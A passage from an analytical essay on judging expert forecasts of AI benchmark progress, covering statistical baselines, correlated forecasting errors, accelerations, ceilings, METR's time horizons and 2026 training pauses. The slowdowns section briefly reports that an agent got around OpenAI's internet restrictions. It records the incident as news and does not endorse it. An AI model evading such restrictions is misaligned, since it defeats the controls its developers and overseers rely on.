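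Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Some go straight from there to the benchmark score, using an S-shaped curve. The others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a benchmark score. One such measure is a weighted sum of the scores on the other benchmarks. Another is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. These were the typical errors (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points:

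| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the weighted sum of scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting a benchmark score directly from the release date uses the log-odds trend from the imaginary example. Using the date to predict a general measure, and then that measure to predict the score, reduces the error by about a third, perhaps because the general measure draws on more data than any single benchmark.

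The organiser can also use a backtest to set the width of the baseline's ranges, so that she can score it like another expert. If errors of 8.2 points follow a normal distribution, the 5% and 95% quantiles lie about 13.5 points either side of the median. This range is almost certainly too narrow for a forecast a year ahead, because Pimpale and colleagues had few frontier models to test on and some of their test periods lasted only two months.

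They also published forecasts for January 2026, using release dates and Elo ratings. Three of these are for benchmarks in the AI Digest survey for 2025, which makes it possible to calculate the skill of the survey's median forecasts. The no-change column uses the corrected starting records for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62% | 45% | 0.61 |
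| Statistical forecast | 87% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Survey median | 88% | 62% | 1.1 |
| Outcome | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |
| Survey's skill against no change | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Survey's skill against the statistical forecast | −0.16 | −0.25 | 0.93 |

The survey's respondents look skilful on all three benchmarks when compared with a forecast of no change. They did slightly worse than the statistical forecast on two benchmarks and far better on RE-Bench, but this second comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Pimpale and colleagues published the statistical forecast a few weeks after the survey closed, so they may have known a little more. But their RE-Bench figure came from test runs in which METR had made little effort to get the best out of the models, so it wasn't a forecast of the highest score. That leaves two usable benchmarks, on which several hundred people who followed AI closely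 did about as well as the statistical forecast.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into a single measure of general ability and extrapolates the scores of the models that led at their release. It forecasts a gain over three years of about twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The paper also fits the trend only to models released before October 2024, around when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) were arriving. It calls this cutoff deliberately pessimistic and notes that a similar acceleration in future could make the main forecast wrong. Statistical baselines, like expert forecasts, are therefore most trustworthy while the causes of progress stay the same.

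### Adjusting for difficulty

If experts answer different questions, their average Brier scores depend partly on which ones they chose, as *An IRT forecasting model* points out. Someone who answers only questions about nearly saturated benchmarks will have a very good average.

ForecastBench, the test of language models' forecasting ability that Karger and colleagues introduced, had this problem once new models began answering questions that earlier forecasters had never seen. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the remedy, which is to adjust each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For questions taken from prediction markets, they judge difficulty by how badly the market itself did. For questions generated from datasets, they use a two-way fixed effects model, which in its basic form is

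score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + chance error

Here aᵢ is the forecaster's level and dⱼ is the question's difficulty. The model estimates both together from the questions that forecasters have in common.

For example, suppose one expert averages a loss of 0.05 on her questions and another averages 0.15 on his. If a typical forecaster would have averaged 0.04 on hers and 0.20 on his, the second expert is better than typical and the first slightly worse. An organiser without a market could use the baseline forecast's loss to measure difficulty. Subtracting that loss also avoids the problem the skill score has when the baseline happens to be almost exactly right.

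The adjusted scores are easier to read as skill scores, the fraction by which they improve on the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Bastani and colleagues report adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which convert to skill scores of 0.68 and 0.60. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports newer adjusted scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems, which convert to 0.66 and 0.59.

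These comparisons rely heavily on the model. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues could only link them through other AI systems that had answered some of GPT-4.5's questions and some of the superforecasters'. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It says the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and nobody has compared them with newer systems on the same questions.

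ForecastBench results also show that a forecaster can score well by copying. When Bastani and colleagues included the market's forecast in the prompt, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with that forecast and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions. This put GPT-4.5 first among the AI systems on market questions, though it added almost nothing to the market's forecast. Similarly, an expert who copies last year's trend scores well in a year when the trend continues, while adding almost nothing to it. Adjusting for difficulty doesn't reveal this, because it corrects for some forecasters having easier questions than others, and here everyone could have answered their questions by extending the trend.

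### How closely benchmark scores move together

The accuracy score in the Classical Model treats every question as a separate test. This is unreasonable for benchmark results if an expert can infer a great deal about progress on other benchmarks from progress on one, as current data suggest she can.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, finds an even smaller difference. The average correlation between benchmarks meant to measure the same capability is within about 0.01 of the average between benchmarks meant to measure different ones. Mixing coding, mathematics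 and science questions therefore adds less variety than an organiser might expect.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard on which one organisation had tested every model under the same conditions. Across 96 model configurations (some of them the same model at different settings), the twelve benchmarks had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated.

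Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at everything. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between models' general capability and their release dates. Epoch AI warns that correlations come out higher when the models span many years, because a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on nearly any test. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a linear trend in release date could predict, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Release dates therefore explained some of the agreement between benchmarks, but most of it remained. Zhu also cites a study by Kearns (2026) of a different leaderboard, in which removing the effect of model scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

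The correlations may also change over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared four benchmarks within separate periods. The average correlation was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 for those released from September 2024 onwards, when some models began to specialise in reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, so it may well be noise.

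For predicting future benchmark scores, why they rise together matters more than how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers have the money to work on all of them at once. Past scores would look much the same in either world. The post finds slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at agentic tasks (acting on a computer over many steps) but not at advanced mathematics. Even in a contingent world, the scores would share a cause, because a fall in investment could slow progress on every benchmark.

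### Correlated scores and correlated errors

These correlations measure whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. To know how many separate tests a question set contains, the organiser instead needs to know whether experts who forecast too low on one question tend to forecast too low on the others, and the two correlations can be very different.

If every benchmark rises by about ten points a year, with small, independent fluctuations, newer models beat older ones on all of them and the scores are almost perfectly correlated. But an expert who knows the trend is wrong only about the fluctuations, so her errors are independent. Twenty questions therefore give twenty separate tests of how well she judges small fluctuations.

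Suppose the models released in any given month have different strengths, so their scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. If a new training method then raises the frontier score on every benchmark, an expert who didn't expect the method will have forecast too low on all twenty questions for the same reason.

No one seems to have published an estimate of the correlation between experts' forecasting errors on AI benchmarks. Past forecasts suggest that the correlation varies, because the errors on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI questions were all in the same direction, while those in the AI Digest survey were mixed.

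The correlation between errors on different questions is hardest to measure in a quiet period. While the shared cause behaves as everyone expected, the remaining errors are small and unrelated, so the questions look more independent than they are. The correlation becomes visible in a year when something changes, which is the kind of year the organiser was worried about.

### The effective number of questions

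Calleo derives a correction to the Classical Model for questions that share a cause. For each question, he finds the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the outcome fell, such as the 30th or 90th. If the questions share a cause, the outcomes may all fall at high percentiles even when the expert is calibrated. Calleo converts these percentiles to a normal scale and uses ρ for the correlation between two of the converted values.

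From the correlations he calculates a design effect, δ, which measures how much more the counts in the bins vary than they would if the questions were independent. The effective number of questions is N/δ. If every pair of questions has the same correlation and experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the formula is approximately

δ = 1 + (N − 1)(0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + …)

The coefficients depend only on which quantiles the organiser asks for. They are small because the bins discard information. Two closely related outcomes can still fall on opposite sides of a median. Terms after the third add little unless the correlation is very high.

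With twenty questions and a correlation of 0.5, the first term alone gives δ = 1 + 19 × 0.271 × 0.5 = 3.57. The remaining terms can only increase δ, so the twenty questions provide at most as much information as about 5.6 independent ones. Including the later terms reduces that number to about 4.

| Correlation between errors | At most (first term only) | With the later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.2 | 12.8 |
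| 0.25 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, going from twenty questions to forty raises the effective number of questions from about 4.0 to 4.3. Calleo shows that this number cannot exceed 3.684 divided by the lowest correlation between any two questions, a limit of about 7 here.

To correct an expert's accuracy score, the organiser divides the statistic T by δ before looking up the p-value. Software for the Classical Model has long had a setting for this, called calibration power, but until now nobody had offered a statistical basis for choosing its value. In the earlier scoring example with ten questions, the two experts' accuracy scores were 0.55 and 0.0006. If their errors on different questions had a correlation of 0.5, δ would be about 2.9 and the scores would become 0.87 and 0.11. The first expert's weight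 would fall from more than 900 times the second's to less than eight times.

### What the correction changes

Calleo simulated calibrated experts answering questions with a shared cause and counted how many scored below 0.05, as about one in twenty should. The table below shows the results for the strongest dependence he tried. The last column uses a version of the correction that estimates the dependence from the experts' own answers.

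| Questions | Effective number | Below 0.05, original score | Below 0.05, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 9.9 | 39.1% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 12.7 | 68.4% | 8.9% |

A longer question set is much less fair to the experts here, because the original score counts the same surprise again with each question.

Even with a corrected score, dependent questions are weak evidence of whether an expert's ranges are too narrow. With thirty moderately dependent questions, a score that allowed for the true dependence caught only 34% of the experts whose ranges were about a third too narrow, roughly half as many as with independent questions. The original score flagged 72% of these experts, but it also failed more than a quarter of the calibrated ones.

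The correction didn't improve the pooled forecasts. In the simulated panels with the strongest dependence and no cut-off, the original weights gave 17% to 19% less error than equal weights, and the corrected weights gave 14% to 17% less. Calleo explains that the original score penalises all experts too harshly, but it penalises the bad ones most, which still usefully shifts weight away from them. He therefore recommends the correction for interpreting scores and setting cut-offs, but doesn't claim that it improves forecasts.

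That result may not carry over to AI. In the simulations, bad experts were biased or overconfident in the same way on every question, and the new questions came from the same process as the old ones. Penalizing experts harshly is useful if they will be wrong again, but it does harm if they were only wrong because they expected a change that hadn't happened yet.

Calleo also recalculated the scores in the 45 published studies under a range of assumed design effects. With δ = 2, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 falls from 75.1% to 52.5%. The optimised weights move by more than 5% of the total in 44.4% of the studies, and the expert with the most weight changes in 8.9%. Even with δ = 1.25, the weights move that much in 28.9% of the studies. He had no information about how dependent most of the questions were, so these figures show only how sensitive the results are to the assumed design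 effect.

He could estimate it in three of the studies, because their questions asked for similar quantities in different regions and periods. Two were about political violence and conflict, and one was about oil and economic growth. Their sets of 21, 18 and 20 questions provided about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent questions. Under other plausible assumptions, the effective number for the oil study ranged from 7.8 to 13.6. The correction didn't bring any panel as a whole up to an acceptable score, but in the oil study it raised the best expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107. It also gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight in that study, whereas the original analysis had given the best expert all of it.

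The range is wide because the answers to one set of questions can't fully separate two explanations. If every outcome is higher than an expert expected, she may be biased towards low forecasts, or she may be calibrated and one unexpected shared cause may have raised all the outcomes. Calleo says that separating these explanations takes outside information, such as earlier results for the same quantities. For AI benchmarks, that means results from several periods of progress, and many current benchmarks are too new to provide them. METR's large share of the available results adds another possible shared cause.

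### Two experts and one trend

Although the shared cause has so far made an expert look worse than she is, it makes a confident expert look better than she is when the trend is steady.

Suppose the organiser asks two experts how likely the current trend is to hold over the next year on each of ten benchmarks. Expert A says 98% for every benchmark and Expert B says 80%. The trend holds on all ten. How much more should the organiser now trust A?

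On each question, A gave the outcome 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 times as much probability as B. If the ten questions are independent, the organiser multiplies the ratios to get 1.225¹⁰, or about 7.6. If all ten depend on whether one trend continues, she has seen only one event, and the combined ratio is about 1.2.

She can use the ratio to update the experts' weights, starting from equal ones, and then average their probabilities of a trend break on the next question:

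| | Evidence for A over B | Weight on A | Pooled chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten results | 1 to 1 | 50% | 11.0% |
| Ten independent questions | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | 4.1% |
| Two independent groups of five | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 9.2% |
| One shared trend | 1.2 to 1 | 55% | 10.1% |

Counting the results as ten separate successes cuts the pooled chance of a break by more than half, but the chance should hardly change if all ten depend on the same trend. The difference grows with the length of the forecast. If each expert thinks the risk is the same every year, A puts the probability of a break within five years at about 10%, and B puts it at 67%. The pooled probability is 16% with the weights for independent questions and 36% with the weights for a shared trend.

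B's answers alone don't show which calculation is right, because he could forecast 80% on each of ten questions whether or not he thinks the benchmarks are independent. If he thinks they are independent, he expected about two of the ten trends to fail and gave only an 11% chance to none failing, so the result counts against him. If he thinks the trends will either all hold or all fail, he gave an 80% chance to what happened. The organiser can find out which he believes by asking him for the probability that all ten trends will hold. Karger and colleagues did something similar in half of the original ForecastBench questions, where they paired two events and asked for the probability of each combination so that forecasters had to consider how the events were related.

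Counting the ten results separately would be a far worse mistake if the one shared trend had failed. B would then have given the outcome ten times as much probability as A did, but the separate count would raise that ratio to ten billion to one.

Other scores have the same problem. On the Brier score, A averages 0.0004 and B averages 0.04. A baseline that gives the trend a 100% chance of continuing has a loss of zero, so no expert can beat it in a year without a break. In the Classical Model, the two experts get equal accuracy scores if each has five outcomes below their medians and five above, all inside their outer quantiles. Whoever gave the narrower ranges then gets more weight, so an expert who had widened her ranges to allow for a break would get less weight in every year without one.

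Results from a period when the trend held therefore can't show which expert would have foreseen a break. The experts who were most confident that the trend would continue score best. Such an expert may have understood the causes of progress well, or may never have considered that they could change, and the ten results would be the same in both cases.

### When confidence in the trend is justified

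A defender of A can reply that she may be right, since some trends last for decades. If this one fails once in fifty years, 98% is the correct answer, and B will raise nine false alarms for every justified one. An organiser who refuses to count years without a break as evidence would keep giving B half the weight however often he was wrong. People who acted on the pooled forecast would then keep preparing for breaks that didn't happen.

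The reply is correct in principle, because each separate period in which the trend could have broken but didn't is evidence for A. But this evidence accumulates slowly. After ten independent periods without a break, B's 20% is still hard to reject, since a trend with that chance of breaking in each period would survive all ten 11% of the time. It takes fourteen periods to bring this below 5%. Showing in the same way that the risk per period is no more than A's 2% would take about 149. A single break is stronger evidence for B than eleven periods without one are for A. If each period is a year, no AI benchmark has a nearly long enough record, and running more benchmarks over the same few years doesn't lengthen it.

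A year without a break in the trend is stronger evidence if one forecaster thought a break was especially likely that year. Suppose B gave a 60% chance of a break in a particular year, because he expected a shortage of some kind of training data to stall progress, while A gave 5%. If the trend continues, the evidence favours A by 0.95/0.40, or 2.4 to 1. That one year provides as much evidence as four in which B gave his usual 20%. A trend that continued while its causes changed, such as when developers moved from one way of improving models to another, has also passed a harder test than one that rose for a single reason throughout.

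An expert's reasons can supply some of the evidence that the record lacks. If an expert says scores will keep rising because spending on computing power will keep growing, the organiser can check that claim against companies' investment plans. Epoch AI expects that, if the contingent explanation is right, broad improvement will continue only while growth and investment let developers keep working on everything at once. A's 98% is easier to believe for next year, for which the money is already committed, than for a target five years away.

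## What happens when the trend changes

An expert who forecasts one period well may do badly in the next, depending on how the trend changes. Scores can start to rise faster or slower, jump, or reach a ceiling. A benchmark can also stop giving usable results while AI systems keep improving.

### Faster growth

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI uses it to track long-term trends because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (released August 2025) at 150, and scores other models relative to these two.

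OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record of 130.0 fifteen months later. A line through these two scores rises by about 3.3 points a year. Extending the line gives 131.6 for December 2024 and 133.7 for August 2025, but the records on those dates were 142.7 and 150.0.

Suppose an organiser in June 2024 had tested two experts on the growth in scores since GPT-4. One expected 3.3 points a year and the other 15. The forecasts below for June 2024 start from GPT-4's score, and the later ones start from the record score in June 2024.

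| | June 2024 (test) | December 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who expects 3.3 points a year | 130.0 | 131.6 | 133.7 |
| Expert who expects 15 points a year | 144.9 | 137.4 | 147.0 |
| Record | 130.0 | 142.7 | 150.0 |

The organiser would have chosen the first expert, who would then have missed the later records by 11 and 16 points. The second expert failed the test by 15 points but missed those records by only 5 and 3.

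Nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time, because Epoch AI calculated the index afterwards. The line also joins just two record points, and the first is uncertain. A later edition of the index puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Scores in that range are consistent with anything from no growth to about 7 points a year.

The record in June 2024 also depends on the edition. In the edition that scores GPT-4 at 125.8, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line from GPT-4 through that score rises by 5.5 points a year and gives 135.4 for December 2024 and 138.9 for August 2025. Epoch AI, using data back to December 2021, estimates growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024. Adding 8 points a year to the June 2024 record gives 133.9 and 139.0 for the same months. All these forecasts are at least 6 points too low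 for December 2024 and 11 too low for August 2025, so the acceleration appears whichever trend line is used.

An organiser who then switched to the second expert would have done well. Adding Epoch AI's 14 to 15 points a year to the December 2024 record gives about 167 or 168 by September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's new model 166, and Epoch AI's page on the model gave 167. But Epoch AI fitted the slope to much of the same period, so a close match was partly to be expected. The 15-point slope allows a fairer test because Epoch AI estimated it from data up to December 2025. Starting from that month's record of 155.1, it gives 166 for September 2026, so the trend held for about nine months after the data used to fit it.

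Growth may have changed again since then, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Its main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

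This estimate depends heavily on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, and 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that performance jumped once, with Mythos, and that the rate of improvement otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that conclusion hard to defend. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

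Public data can't settle the matter either. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose by 18 points a year from October 2025 to June 2026, but by 15 points a year when measured from December. The difference comes from two new records, one set in November and one in December.

If Anthropic's growth has doubled, experts who looked right about its models in 2025 may now be too cautious. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

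### Sudden jumps

In December 2024, o3 raised the record on FrontierMath from 2.0% to 24%, and the record then took a year to reach 40.7%. The odds of solving a problem rose fifteenfold at once, then 2.2-fold over the next twelve months (or threefold, starting from Epoch AI's lower result for o3). A forecast for 2024 that allowed for no jump would have been far too low. Expecting another jump of the same size in 2025 would have led to a forecast of 83%, which was far too high.

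Growth then sped up again. An expert who saw the odds rise 2.2-fold in 2025 and expected the same in 2026 would have forecast a score of about 60% for the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 87% on the benchmark's three easier tiers by June. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems that month, so this score may not be strictly comparable with the earlier one, but the corrections are unlikely to explain a 46-point gain. The score also exceeds the 75% that the median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel forecast for the end of 2030.

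Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%. The foundation later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, the latter with its own standard harness.

Someone who saw only the first score had almost no way of forecasting the others. On the flat start of an S-shaped curve, very different growth rates look almost identical. Suppose one expert in March expected the odds on ARC-AGI-3 to triple every month and another expected them to double every year:

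| Expected growth in the odds | March | April | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling every month | 0.5% | 1.5% | 79% |
| Doubling every year | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

These experts would have differed by one percentage point on a calibration question that resolved in April. If the score had stayed at 0.5% that month because nobody released a new model, the second expert would have looked slightly better. By September, they differed by 78 points, and the first expert was much closer to the actual score.

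Small benchmarks make this worse. If a system solves none of 50 problems, its true chance of solving a typical one could easily be 0.1% or 5%. Going from 0.1% to 5% takes less than four months if the odds of success triple every month, but almost six years if they double every year. A score of zero therefore doesn't show how fast the system's ability is growing or how close the steep part of the curve is.

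Many hard problems also need a long series of correct steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and a system gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it solves about 1% of such problems. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. An expert who watches only the final score may therefore see little change for a long time and then a sudden rise, even if the system has improved steadily on each step. An expert who knows how systems fail on individual steps has useful evidence, but an answer to a question about the final score doesn't include it.

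### Ceilings

When FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored under 10%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75% in spring 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and then solved the last problem unsolved by any AI system, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 during this period, but that change could not plausibly alter the overall pattern.

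Once a score is near the ceiling, forecasting questions no longer distinguish well between experts. If the score starts at 88%, an expert who expects the odds to double forecasts 94%, and one who expects them to quadruple forecasts 97%, a difference of about one problem out of 43. If it starts at 20%, their forecasts are 33% and 50%.

A ceiling can also be well below 100%, and its level may be unknown. When SWE-bench Verified ended 2025 at 80.9%, below the median forecast, Epoch AI found the result slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, since analyses available at the time suggested that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. In Epoch AI's own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

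OpenAI's audit soon afterwards put the number of faulty problems at 82 or more. If no model could pass the tests for these problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, or 418 problems. But a score of 87% requires solving 435, so models must have passed the tests for some of the faulty problems, possibly because they had seen some of the problems in training. An organiser at the end of 2025 couldn't have known whether the ceiling was 84%, 87% or higher.

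While benchmark scores are rising steeply, the experts who expect the largest gains look the most accurate. If an organiser selects experts on those results, the chosen experts' forecasts will be too high when scores level off near the benchmark's ceiling.

### The end of usable measurement

METR's time horizon avoids the 100% ceiling because it measures task length. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to how long each task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

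According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of these rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

In the same METR table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. An expert who trusted the long-run rate would have expected 158 minutes by then, and one who trusted the 89-day rate since 2024 would have expected about 500. METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026, so the actual growth may have been somewhat slower. The 89-day rate is also based partly on models released during those nine months, whose results an expert in February 2025 wouldn't have had.

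METR then ran out of tasks long enough to measure the horizon reliably. Globaia, which tracks the series, shows the horizon rising from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, about 15 doublings, and notes that METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable. If a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks in the set, METR has to use the shape of the curve to estimate the task length at which the system would succeed 50% of the time, with few or no tasks near that length.

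A horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would grow to 45 hours by October if it doubled every four months, or to 29 hours if it doubled every seven. METR's tasks can't reliably distinguish between these two values, so when experts disagree about the current pace of progress, the measurements may not show who is right.

This causes a particular problem for question sets. Suppose an organiser asked at the start of 2026 whether the horizon would exceed 32 hours by the end of the year. One expert said 80% and another 20%. There are three ways to settle the question, and none is fair:

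- If the organiser counts an unreliable estimate, the answer may depend on how METR drew its curve.
- If the organiser answers No because nobody published a reliable value above 32 hours, the first expert gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the second gets 0.04, even if systems really did pass 32 hours.
- If the organiser annuls the question, neither expert gets a score, although the first may have been right.

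An organiser who annuls every question whose result went beyond the measuring range is removing questions because AI systems did well. The remaining questions come disproportionately from slower periods and easier thresholds, so forecasters who expected the fastest progress will get too little credit. METR supplies so much of the public record that a gap in its measurements could affect a large part of a question set at once.

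Private measurements can't easily fill the gap. Anthropic has scores for unreleased models, and METR saw some of them, but outsiders can't use redacted results to settle a question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster.

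### Slowdowns

The longest flat stretch on the Epoch Capabilities Index came right after GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no model overtook it until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. In Epoch AI's later edition of the index, Claude 3 Opus raised the top score by only 0.3 points. An expert who forecast no change would have been almost exactly right for a year, but growth then rose to 14 to 15 points a year. Since then, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks.

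In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately held back some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

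Published results show no slowdown so far. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon among November's releases. The highest score on its index was 58 in late September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If Artificial Analysis didn't change the index in between, the record rose by 7 points in about two months. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that both models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

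However, the pauses were too short to produce a visible slowdown. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide. Even if every developer had stopped for three months, the loss would have been about 3.5 points, still less than the width of that interval.

A frontier score also depends on whichever company is ahead, so it can keep rising while one developer pauses. It counts only published results, so it can miss models that haven't been released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, a period in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

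Withholding a model can produce the opposite error by making progress look slower than it is. Suppose an expert correctly forecast that OpenAI would build a model that could score 95% on some benchmark by October, but OpenAI decided not to release it. The public record stays at 85%, so her forecast counts as 10 points too high. That result doesn't show that she judged AI capabilities correctly and was wrong only about a safety decision. Restricted releases raise a similar problem. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, so whether its results count depends on how the organiser worded the forecasting question.

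If a long slowdown does come, experts chosen for their accuracy in 2025 and 2026 will probably forecast too high. After a full year without progress, an expert who expected scores to rise 14 points a year would be 14 points too high. Whether governments or companies will agree to such a halt depends on politics and business. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. An expert's record on benchmark scores is little evidence of how well she can predict which side will prevail.

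### Whether the breaks come from the choice of scale

Someone could object that most of these breaks are artefacts. On this view, AI systems' underlying ability grows smoothly, and it only seems to jump because a particular benchmark turns it into a score between 0% and 100%. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the analysts use a standard model of this kind to build a mathematics index:

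P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is a system's chance of solving a question, θ is its ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If θ rises steadily, P follows an S-shaped curve. Scores on a benchmark of similarly difficult questions will therefore stay near zero and then rise steeply, even though the trend in ability hasn't changed.

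ARC-AGI-3 fits this view well. Its score rose by about 30 points in the four months to July and 33 points in the next six weeks, but the odds roughly tripled each month in both periods, so growth was nearly steady on the log-odds scale. Three results can't establish a trend, but they provide no evidence of a break after March.

The aggregate Epoch Capabilities Index also rose at close to its usual pace while FrontierMath scores jumped. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.1 on the index, 4.4 points more than o1 had scored four months earlier, which is a rate of about 13 points a year. The FrontierMath jump also appears on the log-odds scale, since the odds rose fifteenfold, but it was specific to that kind of problem. Lee's figures show a similar difference between fields for GPT-6 Astra, which scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five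 months of progress at the recent rate.

But the trend in the aggregate index also changed in 2024. To test whether the change was real, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of progress. The curves included a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several smoothly accelerating curves. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This resembles a forecaster's task, and it penalises curves that fit the past only because they are too flexible.

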